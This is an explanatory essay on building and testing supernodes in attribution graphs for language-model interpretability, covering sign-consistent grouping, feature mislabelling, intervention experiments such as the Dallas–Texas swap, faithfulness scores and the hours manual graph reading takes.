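Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects of any interventions. These choices depend so much on judgement that a researcher who saw the results of an intervention first could choose a grouping that made them look tidy.

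### Keeping the signs consistent

Besides these criteria, Ameisen and colleagues generally prefer that the nodes in a supernode promote each other and that their effects on later nodes have the same sign.

It makes more sense to treat a group of features as a single component of the mechanism if its members promote each other, as in a chain of features for the same city where each helps activate the next. Two features in the same layer can't promote each other directly, because an edge exists only if the source feature writes to the residual stream before the target reads from it. Two features for "Digital" in the same layer could therefore belong together only because of what they have in common, such as the later nodes they promote.

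The preference about signs has a more practical basis. When researchers combine several features into one box, they also combine the arrows leaving those features. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group has three members with these effects on the same later node:

+4 + 3 − 6 = +1

Suppose a researcher groups three features that all strongly affect a later node. Two of them raise the node's input by a total of 7, and the third lowers it by 6. The diagram would show one weak arrow of +1, hiding these opposing effects. Someone who suppressed the entire group would lower the node's total input by only 1, and might conclude that these features hardly matter. Splitting the group by sign gives separate arrows of +7 and −6, which show two parts of the model in competition.

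Taking absolute values first does not solve the problem. The total would then be 13, which correctly indicates a strong influence but not its direction.

The same kind of sum is part of the weighted average that gives the edges between supernodes. For a source group S and a target group T,

edge(S→T) = Σ (over t in T) e(t) · [Σ (over s in S) A′(s→t)] / Σ (over t in T) e(t)

Here A′(s→t) is the rescaled edge between two nodes, and e(t) is the fraction of node t's input that comes from outside its own group. Suppose that T has two members. The first receives 0.6 of its input from S and 0.9 from outside T in total. The second receives 0.1 from S and only 0.2 from outside T, because it depends mostly on the first. The edge between the groups is

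(0.9 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1) / (0.9 + 0.2) ≈ 0.51

A plain average would be 0.35. Values with opposite signs within S still cancel, because the inner sum combines the source's members before the weighting applies.

A researcher who grouped features by context alone would put the feature that suppresses "Austin" with the "say Austin" features, because they are active in the same contexts. The suppressing feature's negative effect on the output would then cancel part of the other features' positive effect. The researcher can avoid this by checking the sign of each feature's edge to "Austin" before adding the feature to the group.

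A group can promote one node and inhibit another, as long as its members all affect each node in the same direction. In the Michael Jordan graph, the features related to basketball have positive edges to "basketball" and negative edges to "football". These edges are compatible because both kinds favor "basketball" as the answer.

Checking signs doesn't help when a single feature has opposing effects by different routes. Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. The features for "4 + 5" push the model towards saying "9", which would be wrong. When other features indicate that the calculation continues, the "4 + 5" features also activate features that use 9 as an intermediate result. Regrouping the features can't separate these two effects because the same features produce both. A diagram can show both effects only with two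 arrows from the group to different places.

### Building a supernode in circuit-tracer and Neuronpedia

Ameisen and colleagues built an interface for this work and released a simplified version. Hanna and colleagues added this version to their circuit-tracer library and linked the library to Neuronpedia, a public website for examining the features of language models. Neuronpedia users can type a prompt and get an attribution graph a few seconds later, without writing any code. According to Lin, users had generated almost 5,000 graphs by June 2025.

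The interface has four panes. The first shows the whole pruned graph and has a control for pruning it further. When the user clicks a node, the second pane lists the nodes that contribute most to it and those it contributes to. The third shows the feature's example texts, the tokens it promotes and suppresses most, and a field for writing a label. In the fourth, the user assembles a smaller graph from selected nodes.

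*Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, a page of documentation for the software, lists the steps for building a group:

1. Select a node by clicking on it, and edit its label if necessary.
2. Hold Ctrl (or Cmd) and click to pin the node to the fourth pane.
3. Once there are several pinned nodes, hold G and click on those that belong together. They become one supernode.
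4. Click on the text below the supernode to rename it.

To undo a grouping, the user holds G and clicks the "x" beside the supernode. The software records which nodes the user has grouped, but the user chooses the criteria. Someone following Anthropic's preferences has to look up the edges in the second pane and compare their signs.

The web address of a finished graph contains all the information about its nodes, groups and labels. Researchers can therefore share a grouping by copying the link, and another program can read the groups from the address and intervene on them. Since August 2025, users have also been able to change the activation of an entire supernode in Neuronpedia. Lin (2025) demonstrates this on a version of the Dallas prompt in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*.

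In Neuronpedia's graphs, many of the later-layer features in Gemma-2-2B have labels written by a language model, which appear when the user hovers over a node. These labels save time, but the user reads an interpretation before seeing the evidence. A short, unqualified label such as "cities" may influence which nodes the user groups, even if they later look at the example texts.

### Mistakes in labelling addition

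For most features, researchers have no independent way to check a label, but features involved in addition are an exception. Ameisen and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Haiku on all 10,000 problems of the form "calc: a+b=" with whole numbers a and b from 0 to 99. For each feature active on the equals sign, they plotted its activation with a on one axis and b on the other. The plot shows every problem in this set on which the feature is active.

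The researchers could then compare the plots with the labels they had given the features based on ordinary example texts, and they report having made "numerous mistakes". In one case, they had thought a feature indicated that a sum ends in 5, when it was actually for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 ("_6 + _9").

The example texts make this mistake easy to understand. Lindsey and colleagues describe the "_6 + _9" feature being active in a table of astronomical measurements, where the model has to predict when a period ends. The period started at minute 6, and earlier ones lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the expected answer is 45. The feature is also active in references to academic journals. Volume 36 of *Polymer*, for example, appeared in 1995, which is 36 plus 1959, the year before the first volume. The texts contain no plus sign, and the numbers being added do not always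 appear in the text. The most visible thing the examples share is that the next number ends in 5, and the researchers based their wrong label on that.

A researcher can immediately tell the two possibilities apart from the plots. In 200 of the problems, one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, but 1,000 problems have a sum ending in 5. A "sum ends in 5" feature would also be active on 7 + 8 and 20 + 35, but a "_6 + _9" feature would not.

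The two labels also belong to different stages of the calculation. If a feature reads the final digits of the two numbers directly, with no other features in between, its total input on a problem is a contribution from the first digit plus a contribution from the second. This means that

input(6, 9) + input(7, 8) = input(6, 8) + input(7, 9)

because the same four contributions appear on both sides. If the feature is active on both 6 + 9 and 7 + 8, both terms on the left are above its threshold, so at least one of those on the right must be as well. The feature would then be active on 6 + 8 or 7 + 9, which end in 4 and 6. A general "sum ends in 5" feature can't avoid this in one step. The model needs features for particular pairs of digits first, which Ameisen and colleagues call lookup table features, and these in turn activate features for the sum.

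Anyone who confused the "_6 + _9" feature with features for sums ending in 5 would miss the intermediate step. Following Anthropic's two preferences for supernodes would not necessarily prevent this mistake. The "_6 + _9" feature promotes features for sums ending in 5, and both promote answers ending in 5. A group containing all of them would therefore have members that promote each other and affect the answer with the same sign. It would look like a good supernode even though it merged the step where the model looks up a pair of digits with the step where it represents the result.

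Ameisen and colleagues also had trouble distinguishing features that respond to the approximate size of a number at different scales. They found it hard to tell whether a feature responded only to a few inputs or just appeared to because those inputs were common in the dataset. Looking at more texts from the same dataset would not necessarily resolve this, because if most of the additions in it involved dates, a general feature for addition could easily look like a feature for dates.

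The researchers do not say how many labels they checked or what fraction were wrong, so the error rate is unknown. Their evidence does show that experienced people can mislabel features even in a domain with exact answers. Ameisen and colleagues expect the problem to be much worse for features in less clear-cut domains, such as the dozens of gradations of refusal. They think broad labels like "harmful request" and "unknown entity" probably already combine features with different, specialised roles at different depths in the model.

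The lesson also applies to Lin's "say 8" feature. Its label is based on what follows the feature's strongest activations, the same kind of evidence that misled Anthropic's researchers. The feature does not directly promote 8, but it may do so through later features. Or it may represent some reason to expect an 8 without being an output feature. Its edges in a particular graph would help distinguish these possibilities.

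### Early attempts at clustering

Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate grouping by clustering features using their decoder vectors and clustering nodes using the graph's adjacency matrix, which lists the edge between every pair of nodes. No automated method covered the range of groupings they needed to illustrate their claims about mechanisms.

Clustering by decoder vectors groups features that write similar information. Lindsey and colleagues' results suggest this might be a poor guide to a feature's role, because a modest difference between vectors can correspond to a large difference in function. They compared the features active when Claude 3.5 Haiku is prompted for an antonym with those active when it is prompted for a synonym. The two groups have opposite functions, and substituting one for the other switches the model's answer between antonym and synonym. Yet every antonym feature's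 encoder vector had a positive inner product with every synonym feature's, meaning that they were at least somewhat aligned. The lowest inner product between their decoder vectors was only slightly negative. A clustering method might still have separated the groups if the features within each were more similar to one another than to those in the other.

Clustering by edges takes the prompt into account and would probably do well on the three "Digital" features, since they all promote the same later nodes. The Dallas graph is harder because the "Texas" and "say a capital" features both promote "Austin" directly and also promote the "say Austin" features. A method that looked mainly at outgoing edges might put them in one group, which would hide the two-step reasoning that makes the example interesting. Incoming edges could separate them, since one group depends on "Dallas" and the other on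 "capital". But the method would then need a rule for weighting the two kinds of edges, and the best weighting may vary from graph to graph.

Ameisen and colleagues' negative result should not carry too much weight. They mention their attempts at automatic clustering in a single sentence, without naming the algorithms or giving any scores. Their standard was also demanding, because a clustering method had to reproduce groupings that the researchers had chosen with a particular explanation in mind, without any information about that explanation. The result is better evidence that similarity alone doesn't determine a useful grouping than that automation can't work. *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs*, which calls manual grouping "time-intensive", instead gives the feature descriptions to a language model.

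It is also hard to judge how good the human groupings are. Ameisen and colleagues say that the coherence of their supernodes deserves evaluation, but they did not try to measure it and left readers to judge whether the groups are sensible. One useful test would be to have two people group the features in the same graph independently and compare the results. A clustering method is unlikely to match one person's groups more closely than a second person would.

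The published graphs of the Dallas prompt give some idea of how much the results can differ. Lindsey and colleagues draw two paths that meet at "say Austin", one through "Texas" and the other through "say a capital". Lin describes the reasoning on a similar prompt as a single chain from Dallas to Texas to "capital" to Austin. The comparison isn't a fair test of agreement, because Lin was summarising a graph for a different model and calls the description rough. But the two descriptions differ on whether the "capital" features depend on the "Texas" features, so a reader's understanding of how a model answers the question would depend on which one they saw.

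## How a labelled group is tested by intervention

A supernode diagram describes the local replacement model, but the original model could reach the same answer differently. To check the diagram, researchers change the activations of a group of features in the original model and measure the effect on the other groups and on the output. In the Dallas diagram, for example, "Dallas" leads to "Texas", while "say a capital" depends on the word "capital". If the original model works like this, suppressing the "Dallas" features should weaken "Texas" and leave "say a capital" mostly unchanged.

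### Steering and constrained patching

Researchers usually steer a group by multiplying the activation of each of its features by the same factor. A factor of 1 changes nothing, and a factor of 0 removes the features' contribution. A factor of −2 changes an activation of 4 to −8, although activations can't be negative in an ordinary run. Ameisen and colleagues use negative factors because setting features to zero often isn't enough to change the model's predictions meaningfully. They suspect that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism, and they describe their choice of strengths as "somewhat ad-hoc".

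The strength required also depends on the group. In the acronym graph, the group "say _A" contains a single feature and acts on the output indirectly. Suppressing it with a factor of −1 had only a minor effect on the answer "DAG", but the researchers did see an effect with a factor of −5.

Steering a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) feature is complicated because the feature writes to many layers. Changing what it writes at each layer as the model runs can count the same effect twice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature contributes 2 units to the MLP output of layer 2 and 2 units to that of layer 3. In the original model, layer 3 may write its 2 units only because it reads what layer 2 wrote. In that case, if a researcher removes the contribution at layer 2, layer 3 will already write 2 units less. Subtracting another 2 units there would bring the total change to 6, although the feature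 contributed only 4.

Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with a method they call constrained patching:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its MLP outputs, attention patterns and feature activations.
2. Choose a factor M and a range of layers in which to intervene.
3. For each layer ℓ in the range, calculate a new MLP output:

   new output at ℓ = recorded output at ℓ + Σ (over features in the group) (M − 1) · a · W_dec(→ℓ)

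   where a is a feature's recorded activation and W_dec(→ℓ) is what it writes to layer ℓ per unit of activation.
4. Run the model again, holding the MLP outputs in the range at these values and the attention patterns at their recorded values. MLP layers after the range respond as usual.
5. Compare the activations of the other groups, and the probabilities of the output tokens, with those from the first run.

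Because the researcher calculates every MLP output in the range in advance, a change at one layer can't cause a change at another layer within the range. This prevents double counting, but it also blocks real indirect effects. The "Analytics" features in the acronym graph, for example, mostly act through groups such as "say DA_" and "say DAG" in layers 13 and beyond. If the range covers those layers, suppressing "Analytics" can't influence the answer through these groups. The researchers therefore expected the effect on "DAG" to level off before layer 13 and shrink if they extended the range further.

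An alternative, iterative patching, recalculates the features within the range so that they can respond to the intervention. This captures knock-on effects, but errors can build up because the method repeatedly converts the model's state into features and back. Ameisen and colleagues consider it less suitable for checking particular edges. Hanna and colleagues nevertheless made it the default in circuit-tracer, with constrained patching as an option, so an intervention run with the default settings is a slightly different test from the ones in Anthropic's papers.

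### The Dallas experiments

Claude 3.5 Haiku normally assigns "Austin" a 98% probability as the completion of the Dallas prompt. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed groups from the graph one at a time, using a factor of −2. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unaffected. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin", while "Texas" stayed about the same.

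These two results are more informative together than separately. If suppressing any group simply disrupted the model, both interventions should have weakened "Texas" and "say a capital" alike.

The model's answers also changed in ways that fit the labels. With "Dallas" suppressed, it named other state capitals, mainly Albany (34%) and Sacramento (33%). It was apparently still set to output a capital but no longer had the information about which state. With "say a capital" suppressed, it gave completions that were not capitals.

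Lindsey and colleagues then tested whether they could replace the intermediate step. They took the "California" features from the graph for the Oakland prompt and activated them on the Dallas prompt, while suppressing "Texas" with a factor of −2. The model answered "Sacramento". They repeated this with features from prompts about Savannah, Vancouver, Shanghai and Thessaloniki:

| Group that replaced "Texas" | Strength of the new group | Model's top answer | Probability |
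| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California | +2 | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | +2 | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | +8 | Victoria | 92% |
| China | +8 | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | +8 | Constantinople | 93% |

The swaps are the best evidence for the two-step interpretation. Many kinds of damage could stop a model from saying "Austin", but few would make it say "Sacramento", which appears nowhere in the prompt. If the model had instead memorised the whole sentence about Dallas, we would have no reason to expect that answer.

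The last three swaps are somewhat weaker evidence because they required much stronger activations. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that places other than U.S. states may fit less naturally into the mechanism that the prompt activates. That seems plausible for a question about "the state containing Dallas". But activations this strong may also be far outside the model's normal range.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), a philosophical paper that discusses the Texas–California swap, argues that matching the original model's outputs is weak evidence that a replacement model is faithful to it, since different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. This objection has less force against the swap than against the graph alone because, as the paper notes, the features come from the transcoder but the researchers measure the effect of changing them on the original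 model's output.

### How much of the result was guaranteed

Some of the agreement between a graph and an intervention follows from the method. With attention frozen, an edge in the graph measures the same linear effect that the intervention produces, so the intervention is nearly bound to confirm it. If the intervention's range of layers ends at the layer where the target feature reads its input, agreement is guaranteed.

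Suppose that a graph has the path

A → B → C → output token

and a researcher suppresses A. The fall in B comes, in the words of Ameisen and colleagues, "for free". The real test is whether C and the output then change as expected. In the Dallas case, the fall in "Texas" after suppressing "Dallas" is therefore weak evidence, since the graph has a direct edge between them. The fall in "say Austin" is better evidence, though the graph also has a shortcut from "Dallas" to "say Austin" that could account for some of it.

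Lindsey and colleagues say that effects beyond the intervention range might differ from those in the graph because mechanisms missing from the graph could overwhelm a direct effect, or because an indirect path might not exist in the original model. They regard the effects on the model's output as the most important evidence, because these are easy to interpret and aren't subject to the same artefacts.

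The researchers fixed their labels and groups before running the tests, but they typically tried several intervention layers and used the one with the largest effect. They also chose the steering strengths partly by seeing what worked. Trying several layers is reasonable because constrained patching always blocks part of a group's effect, and no single layer captures all of it. But these choices make the published effects closer to the best case than to the average. The size of an effect is therefore less convincing than its pattern, such as which groups become less active and which capital the model outputs.

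Freezing attention also limits the experiment, because it hides any change that suppressing "Dallas" would normally cause in which words the model attends to. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) lets attention change during its swap tests and argues that this makes positive results stronger evidence. It also compares each labelled group with the same number of randomly chosen features from the same layers.

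Any intervention also changes the model that researchers want to understand. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) examines this problem in methods that search for a circuit, a small set of components responsible for some behaviour. These methods may score a candidate circuit by replacing the signals from the rest of the model and checking whether the output stays the same. The paper points out that a circuit can score well because it happens to be compatible with the replacement signals, even if an equally small circuit matches the model's behaviour better on new examples. It doesn't test supernodes, but clamping MLP outputs and making feature activations negative also alters the model, so a group could have effects under intervention that it doesn't have in an ordinary run.

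The graphs make much more precise predictions than these experiments test. Ameisen and colleagues say that, ideally, one should be able to predict how changing any feature at any layer affects any other feature. In an experiment on the problem 36 + 59, they suppressed the features for the final digit 6, and the model confidently answered 98 instead of 95, as though it had added 9 to itself to get the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the 9 should have given 92, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. The experiment supports the claim that these features help determine the last digit, but the exact mechanism is evidently more complicated.

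### Mechanistic faithfulness

The Dallas experiments test one diagram. Ameisen and colleagues also wanted to know how well graphs agree with the original model in general. They define "mechanistic faithfulness" as how similarly the local replacement model and the original model respond to the same change.

In one set of measurements, researchers removed every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time, using constrained patching over a short range of layers. They compared the graph's estimate of each feature's influence on later features, including indirect paths, with the measured change in those later features. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, was 0.72. It is 1 if features with more influence in the graph always have larger measured effects, and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

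A correlation of 0.72 indicates that the graphs are a fairly good guide to which features affect which others, but it is weaker evidence that a particular arrow is right. The influence score has no sign, so the researchers compared it with the absolute size of each change. A feature that strengthened another would still count as agreement even if the graph showed a weakening effect. They also removed single features, so the correlation doesn't measure the accuracy of edges between supernodes.

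In a second set of measurements, they made the same change to the local replacement model and to the original and compared how the two models' internal states moved. One layer later, the cosine similarity between the two movements was about 0.8, where 1 would mean that they pointed in exactly the same direction. The normalised mean squared error was about 0.4. These figures fit together. If two vectors have the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.8, the squared length of the difference between them, as a fraction of the squared length of either, is

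2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4

This suggests that the replacement model gets the size of the response roughly right at first, and that most of the error is in the response's direction.

Ameisen and colleagues found that their predictions were reasonably good a few layers after an intervention but much worse many layers after it. They report that accuracy in direction declines gradually, but they describe the effect on magnitude as potentially "catastrophic" and worse for larger dictionaries. They suspect normalisation is the cause, because the original model rescales its vectors after a change while the local replacement model keeps the old scaling factors.

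This is hard to reconcile with the success of experiments like the Texas–California swap, as the researchers acknowledge. Part of the explanation may be that the swap is a much less demanding test. To predict "Sacramento", a researcher needs to know only roughly what two groups of features do, because the original model carries out the remaining steps. The faithfulness measurements, by contrast, compare the models' entire internal states. The researchers also selected the case studies because their graphs were informative. A successful swap is therefore good evidence about that mechanism on that prompt, but it doesn't show that the rest of the graph is reliable, especially over long paths.

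### Effect, label and coherence

A supernode diagram implies that each group affects the output, has the right label and contains features that belong together. An intervention tests the first claim directly but gives more limited evidence about the other two.

The Dallas swaps provide some support for the labels, because exchanging the "Texas" and "California" groups would be unlikely to produce the right capital if they did not carry information about which state the question concerns. But an intervention can separate two possible labels only if they lead to different predictions. Anthropic's researchers had mistaken a "_6 + _9" feature for a "sum ends in 5" feature. On 36 + 59, suppressing the feature should make an answer ending in 5 less likely under either label. To separate the two labels, researchers would need a sum such as 7 + 8, which ends in 5 but does not add a 6 and a 9.

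Even a successful swap can leave a feature's label ambiguous. Lindsey and colleagues replaced the "_6 + _9" feature with a "_9 + _9" feature on a journal citation, and the model changed the year from 1995 to 1998. This confirms that the features influence the last digit as expected, but it would also fit the labels "sum ends in 5" and "sum ends in 8". To choose between the labels, the researchers needed to know which sums activated each feature.

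Establishing whether the members of a group belong together is even harder, because the researchers intervene on all of them at once. Suppose that suppressing a group of five features lowers the score of "Austin" by 6. Two features could account for 3 each and the other three for nothing, and the result would look the same as if all five contributed. In a real experiment, suppressing the Michael Jordan group had a large effect on the answer "basketball" and a smaller effect on the "sport" group. This supports the claim that there are two parallel paths, but it doesn't show whether the feature that responds more strongly to "synergy" should be in the group.

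Researchers could test whether a group is coherent by suppressing each member separately and checking whether it affects the same later groups in the same direction. A member with no effect of its own might still belong, since other features could compensate for its absence, but one with the opposite effect would be a reason to split the group. Ameisen and colleagues did not measure coherence. They left readers to judge it by inspecting the features in the interactive graphs, but those readers rely largely on the same example texts and token lists that the researchers used to form the groups.

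## What it costs to read a graph by hand

Papers on automating supernodes say the manual work takes one to two researcher-hours per graph, citing Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. In that paper, Lindsey and colleagues limit the estimate to cases where their method works. A trained reader can then pick out key mechanisms in under ten minutes, they write, and "the overall picture is usually clear within 1–2 hours". Checking the picture with interventions can take longer. They present these times as an impression from their own work and give no timings for individual graphs.

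The two-hour figure was also meant as evidence that the method is fast. It appears in a discussion of how long researchers take to find the right hypothesis, which compares the method with starting a research project from scratch. Later papers cite the same figure to show that manual reading is a bottleneck. Both uses are reasonable, since two hours is very little time for a research finding but a lot for a step that someone has to repeat a thousand times.

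Another estimate, from a Neuronpedia video, is that an experienced reader needs about two hours per prompt. This matches the upper end of Anthropic's range, but the two estimates may not be independent, because people from Neuronpedia and Anthropic have worked together on these graphs.

Both estimates are for experienced readers. Lindsey and colleagues say their interface is fairly complex and takes some time to learn. Ameisen and colleagues add that the public version lacks some of the analysis tools they use internally. A newcomer working with public software will probably need more than two hours, at least at first.

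### Why it takes hours

Reading a pruned graph takes longer than computing it. The computation grows only in proportion to the number of active features, and Neuronpedia returns a graph for a short prompt within seconds. But even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues' default settings typically cut the number of nodes by a factor of about 10 and the number of edges by a factor of about 500, which often leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges to read.

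Reading a graph of 300 nodes in two hours allows 24 seconds per node, which isn't enough to look at a feature's example texts, promoted tokens and connections and then write a label. Readers who finish in two hours must be skipping most of the nodes and following the strongest paths back from the output. This is sensible, but it means the published estimates cover finding the main mechanism, not examining the whole graph.

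Longer prompts make bigger graphs. The largest dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku has about 235 features active on an average token, so a 10-token prompt gives roughly 2,350 feature nodes before pruning, and a 20-token prompt gives roughly 4,700. Doubling the prompt length also roughly quadruples the number of node pairs that could have an edge between them. For longer prompts, Ameisen and colleagues can build the graph outwards from the most influential nodes and stop at a chosen number. This limits how many nodes there are to read, but only by treating every unexplored node as an error.

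Each graph also explains the model's output at only one position. Lindsey and colleagues studied a couplet whose second line is "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" and traced the word "rabbit" back through the graph. Explaining every word of that line would take at least seven graphs, or 7 to 14 hours at the published rate. Researchers instead choose the one or two words that seem most interesting, before seeing any of the evidence.

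Finally, a graph covers only one prompt. In the joint review by five organisations, Lindsey and colleagues describe attribution graphs as "execution traces" rather than general algorithms. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general. In an example from the review, the interpretability company Goodfire studied how the small model GPT-2 continues "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. Some features in that graph were very narrow. One was active only when the starting year ended in a number close to 11, so a graph for a war that began in 1745 would presumably contain different features. The researchers noted that a family of graphs over many inputs could give a more global view, but someone would have to read every graph in it.

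### What a smaller graph leaves out

The obvious way to save time is to prune more of the graph. Ameisen and colleagues measure what is lost with two scores. Both range from 0 to 1 and depend on the rescaled edges used for pruning, where the weights of the edges entering each node sum to 1.

The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that can be followed all the way back to the tokens of the prompt without ending at an error node:

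replacement = Σ (over token embeddings e) influence of e on the output

The completeness score looks at each node separately and asks how much of its direct input comes from something other than an error node. It then averages over the nodes, giving more weight to those with more influence on the output:

completeness = Σ (over nodes t) I(t) · [1 − err(t)] / Σ (over nodes t) I(t)

Here I(t) is the influence of node t on the output, and err(t) is the share of that node's input that comes from error nodes. An output token is weighted by its probability.

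A small example, with invented numbers, shows the difference. Suppose that the output node gets 0.8 of its input from one feature and 0.2 from an error node. The feature gets half of its input from the prompt's tokens and half from another error node. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The completeness score is

(1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.8) ≈ 0.67

The completeness score gives partial credit for a feature's link to the output, even when half of the feature's own input is unexplained. The replacement score counts only complete explanations, so it falls quickly as chains get longer. If error nodes supply a tenth of the input at every step, completeness is 0.9 for a chain of any length, but replacement is 0.81 after two steps and 0.66 after four.

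The model completes the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone". With a cross-layer transcoder, the graph for this prompt has a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With a separate transcoder at each layer, completeness is almost the same at 0.78, but replacement is only 0.37. This may be because per-layer transcoders tend to give longer paths, so similar errors at each step would add up to a larger loss. These scores come from only one prompt.

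Ameisen and colleagues count discarded nodes as errors too when they score a pruned graph. They scored the graph at four pruning thresholds for a prompt in which the model completes the acronym of an invented "International Advanced Security Group". The threshold is roughly the share of total influence on the output that the remaining nodes must account for.

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
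| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

The returns from adding nodes diminish quickly. Going from 27 nodes to the default 55 raises completeness by 0.12, while going from 137 to 236 raises it by only 0.04, about a tenth as much per added node. At a constant pace per node, the largest graph would also take over four times as long to read as the default one. Someone who wants only the main mechanism has good reason to stop at 55.

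But at the default setting, 30% of the weighted input in this graph comes from errors or discarded nodes, and the reader can't tell whether anything important was among them. Influence is also an imperfect guide to what matters for an explanation, because many influential nodes do something obvious, and a node that explains an unusual answer may have less influence. Ameisen and colleagues set the thresholds by hand to balance keeping important paths against keeping the graph manageable, and they call their choice arbitrary.

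The acronym prompt is short, which probably helps explain why its default graph has 55 nodes, while pruned graphs often have hundreds. The scores don't depend on labels or groups, so the 55-node graph's completeness would still be 0.70 if a reader mislabelled every feature.

### From one graph to a thousand

At the published estimate of one to two hours per graph, one person would need 1,000 to 2,000 hours to read 1,000 graphs, or 25 to 50 forty-hour weeks. This calculation leaves out any interventions and assumes that people don't get faster with practice or slower with fatigue.

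Users had generated over 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia by the time of the joint review. At one to two hours per graph, reading them all would take 7,000 to 14,000 hours. Presumably nobody has spent even an hour on most of them. Ameisen and colleagues calculated average scores over only 260 prompts because generating the graphs took a lot of computation. Reading those graphs by hand would have taken another 260 to 520 hours.

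Labelling a whole dictionary by hand is not feasible. At one minute per feature, the 30 million features in the largest dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku would take 500,000 hours, or 250 years for someone who works 2,000 hours a year. One minute is also optimistic for abstract features in the middle layers.

Researchers can label features as they come across them, so they don't need to label the whole dictionary to read a graph. They can also reuse a label when the same feature appears in another graph, so labelling should take less effort as work on a model continues. Grouping benefits much less from earlier work, because whether two features belong together depends on the prompt. Someone has to reconsider the groups for each new graph, even if every feature in it already has a label.

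### How often the hours pay off

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they add that this is hard to quantify precisely. "Satisfying" is their own judgement. They also chose prompts that interested them, so the rate could be higher or lower for prompts chosen at random.

The time it takes to get a useful graph depends on how soon a reader gives up on the failed ones. Assuming three failures for each success, a useful graph takes four to eight hours if failures take as long as successes. If the reader can abandon each failure after ten minutes, the three failures add only half an hour, and the total is 1.5 to 2.5 hours. The true figure is probably in between, because a graph full of error nodes is easy to reject, but one that doesn't show why the model attended to particular tokens can look orderly.

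The reason for a failure can also be unclear. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned rhyming words in only about half of the poems they investigated. The model may not always plan, or the transcoder may lack features for some of the planned words, and more time with the same graphs would not show which.

Some questions require more than one graph. A graph normally includes only active features, but sometimes a model behaves as it does because a feature is inactive. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for "can't answer" are on by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. To find the suppressed features, Ameisen and colleagues paired prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" and focused on features that were active in at least one prompt from each pair. A researcher who had only the Jordan graph would have no reason to suspect that the suppressed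 features existed.

The low success rate matters most when researchers want to rule something out. Suppose that there is a 10% chance that a model has some hidden problem, that reading its graphs would reveal the problem a quarter of the time, and that false alarms never happen. If the reading finds nothing, the chance of a problem falls only to

(0.1 × 0.75) / (0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9) ≈ 0.077

or about 8%. The numbers are invented, but Lindsey and colleagues reach the same conclusion about safety audits. They say that failing to find a problem with their present methods would be only very modest evidence that a model is safe, since there is a significant chance that they would miss it.

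### What the published diagrams leave out

The case studies in Anthropic's papers come from the quarter of attempts that succeeded. Lindsey and colleagues call their examples "undoubtedly a biased sample", shaped by the limits of their tools, and describe them as existence proofs that certain mechanisms operate in certain contexts. The Dallas graph is good evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku can answer a question in two steps without writing the steps down, but it doesn't show how often the model does this. Ten more graphs chosen in the same way wouldn't show that either. To find out, a researcher would have to choose the prompts in advance and report every result, including the graphs that were impossible to interpret, which would be most of them at the published success rate.

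Even a successful graph omits information, and the diagram drawn from it omits more. The transcoder doesn't fully reproduce the model, and pruning removes part of what the transcoder captured. Grouping then replaces the remaining features with a few boxes. The completeness score measures the first two losses but not the third, and Ameisen and colleagues say only that grouping by hand is labour-intensive and probably loses information. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that, even in their best cases, the mechanisms they highlight are a small fraction of what the model is doing. They publish the interactive graphs alongside the diagrams for this reason, but checking a diagram against its graph takes a reader roughly as many hours as drawing it took.

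Manual groups are also hard to compare across prompts. Because of feature splitting, two prompts may use the same mechanism through different features, so Lindsey and colleagues treat the generalisation they find as a lower bound. Conversely, if a researcher gives two groups the same broad label, their diagrams will look alike even if the features in them do different things. Someone with diagrams from a hundred prompts therefore can't tell how often a mechanism recurs just by counting the diagrams that contain a box labelled "Texas".

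### When a few graphs are enough

One reply is that researchers don't need to read many graphs if they use them to come up with hypotheses. Lindsey and colleagues expect that thinking of the right hypothesis will often be the hardest step. Once researchers have one, they can often test it with simpler tools, such as a linear probe, which is a small classifier trained to detect a particular concept in the model's activations. The joint review also separates methods that suggest hypotheses from methods that test them.

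Reading a graph can save a lot of time by reducing the number of explanations a researcher has to test. If a behaviour has 20 plausible explanations and each takes a day to test, working through them could take 20 days. If two hours with a graph narrows the list to one or two, the whole job takes two or three days. The researcher saves considerable time even if three graphs out of four yield nothing.

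The graph for the rhyming couplet, for example, contained features for "rabbit" and "habit" that were active at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. This suggested that the model chooses its rhyme in advance, which the researchers could test. They suppressed both groups of features and activated a group for "green" instead, trying one position at a time. The change affected the final word only when they made it at the line break. This one case was enough to show that the model can plan ahead.

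It is less certain how much of the credit belongs to the graph. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that researchers can find some details, such as the position where a computation occurs, by automatically trying every possibility. They believe their graphs revealed mechanisms they would not have guessed, but they did not record their guesses beforehand or make a blind comparison.

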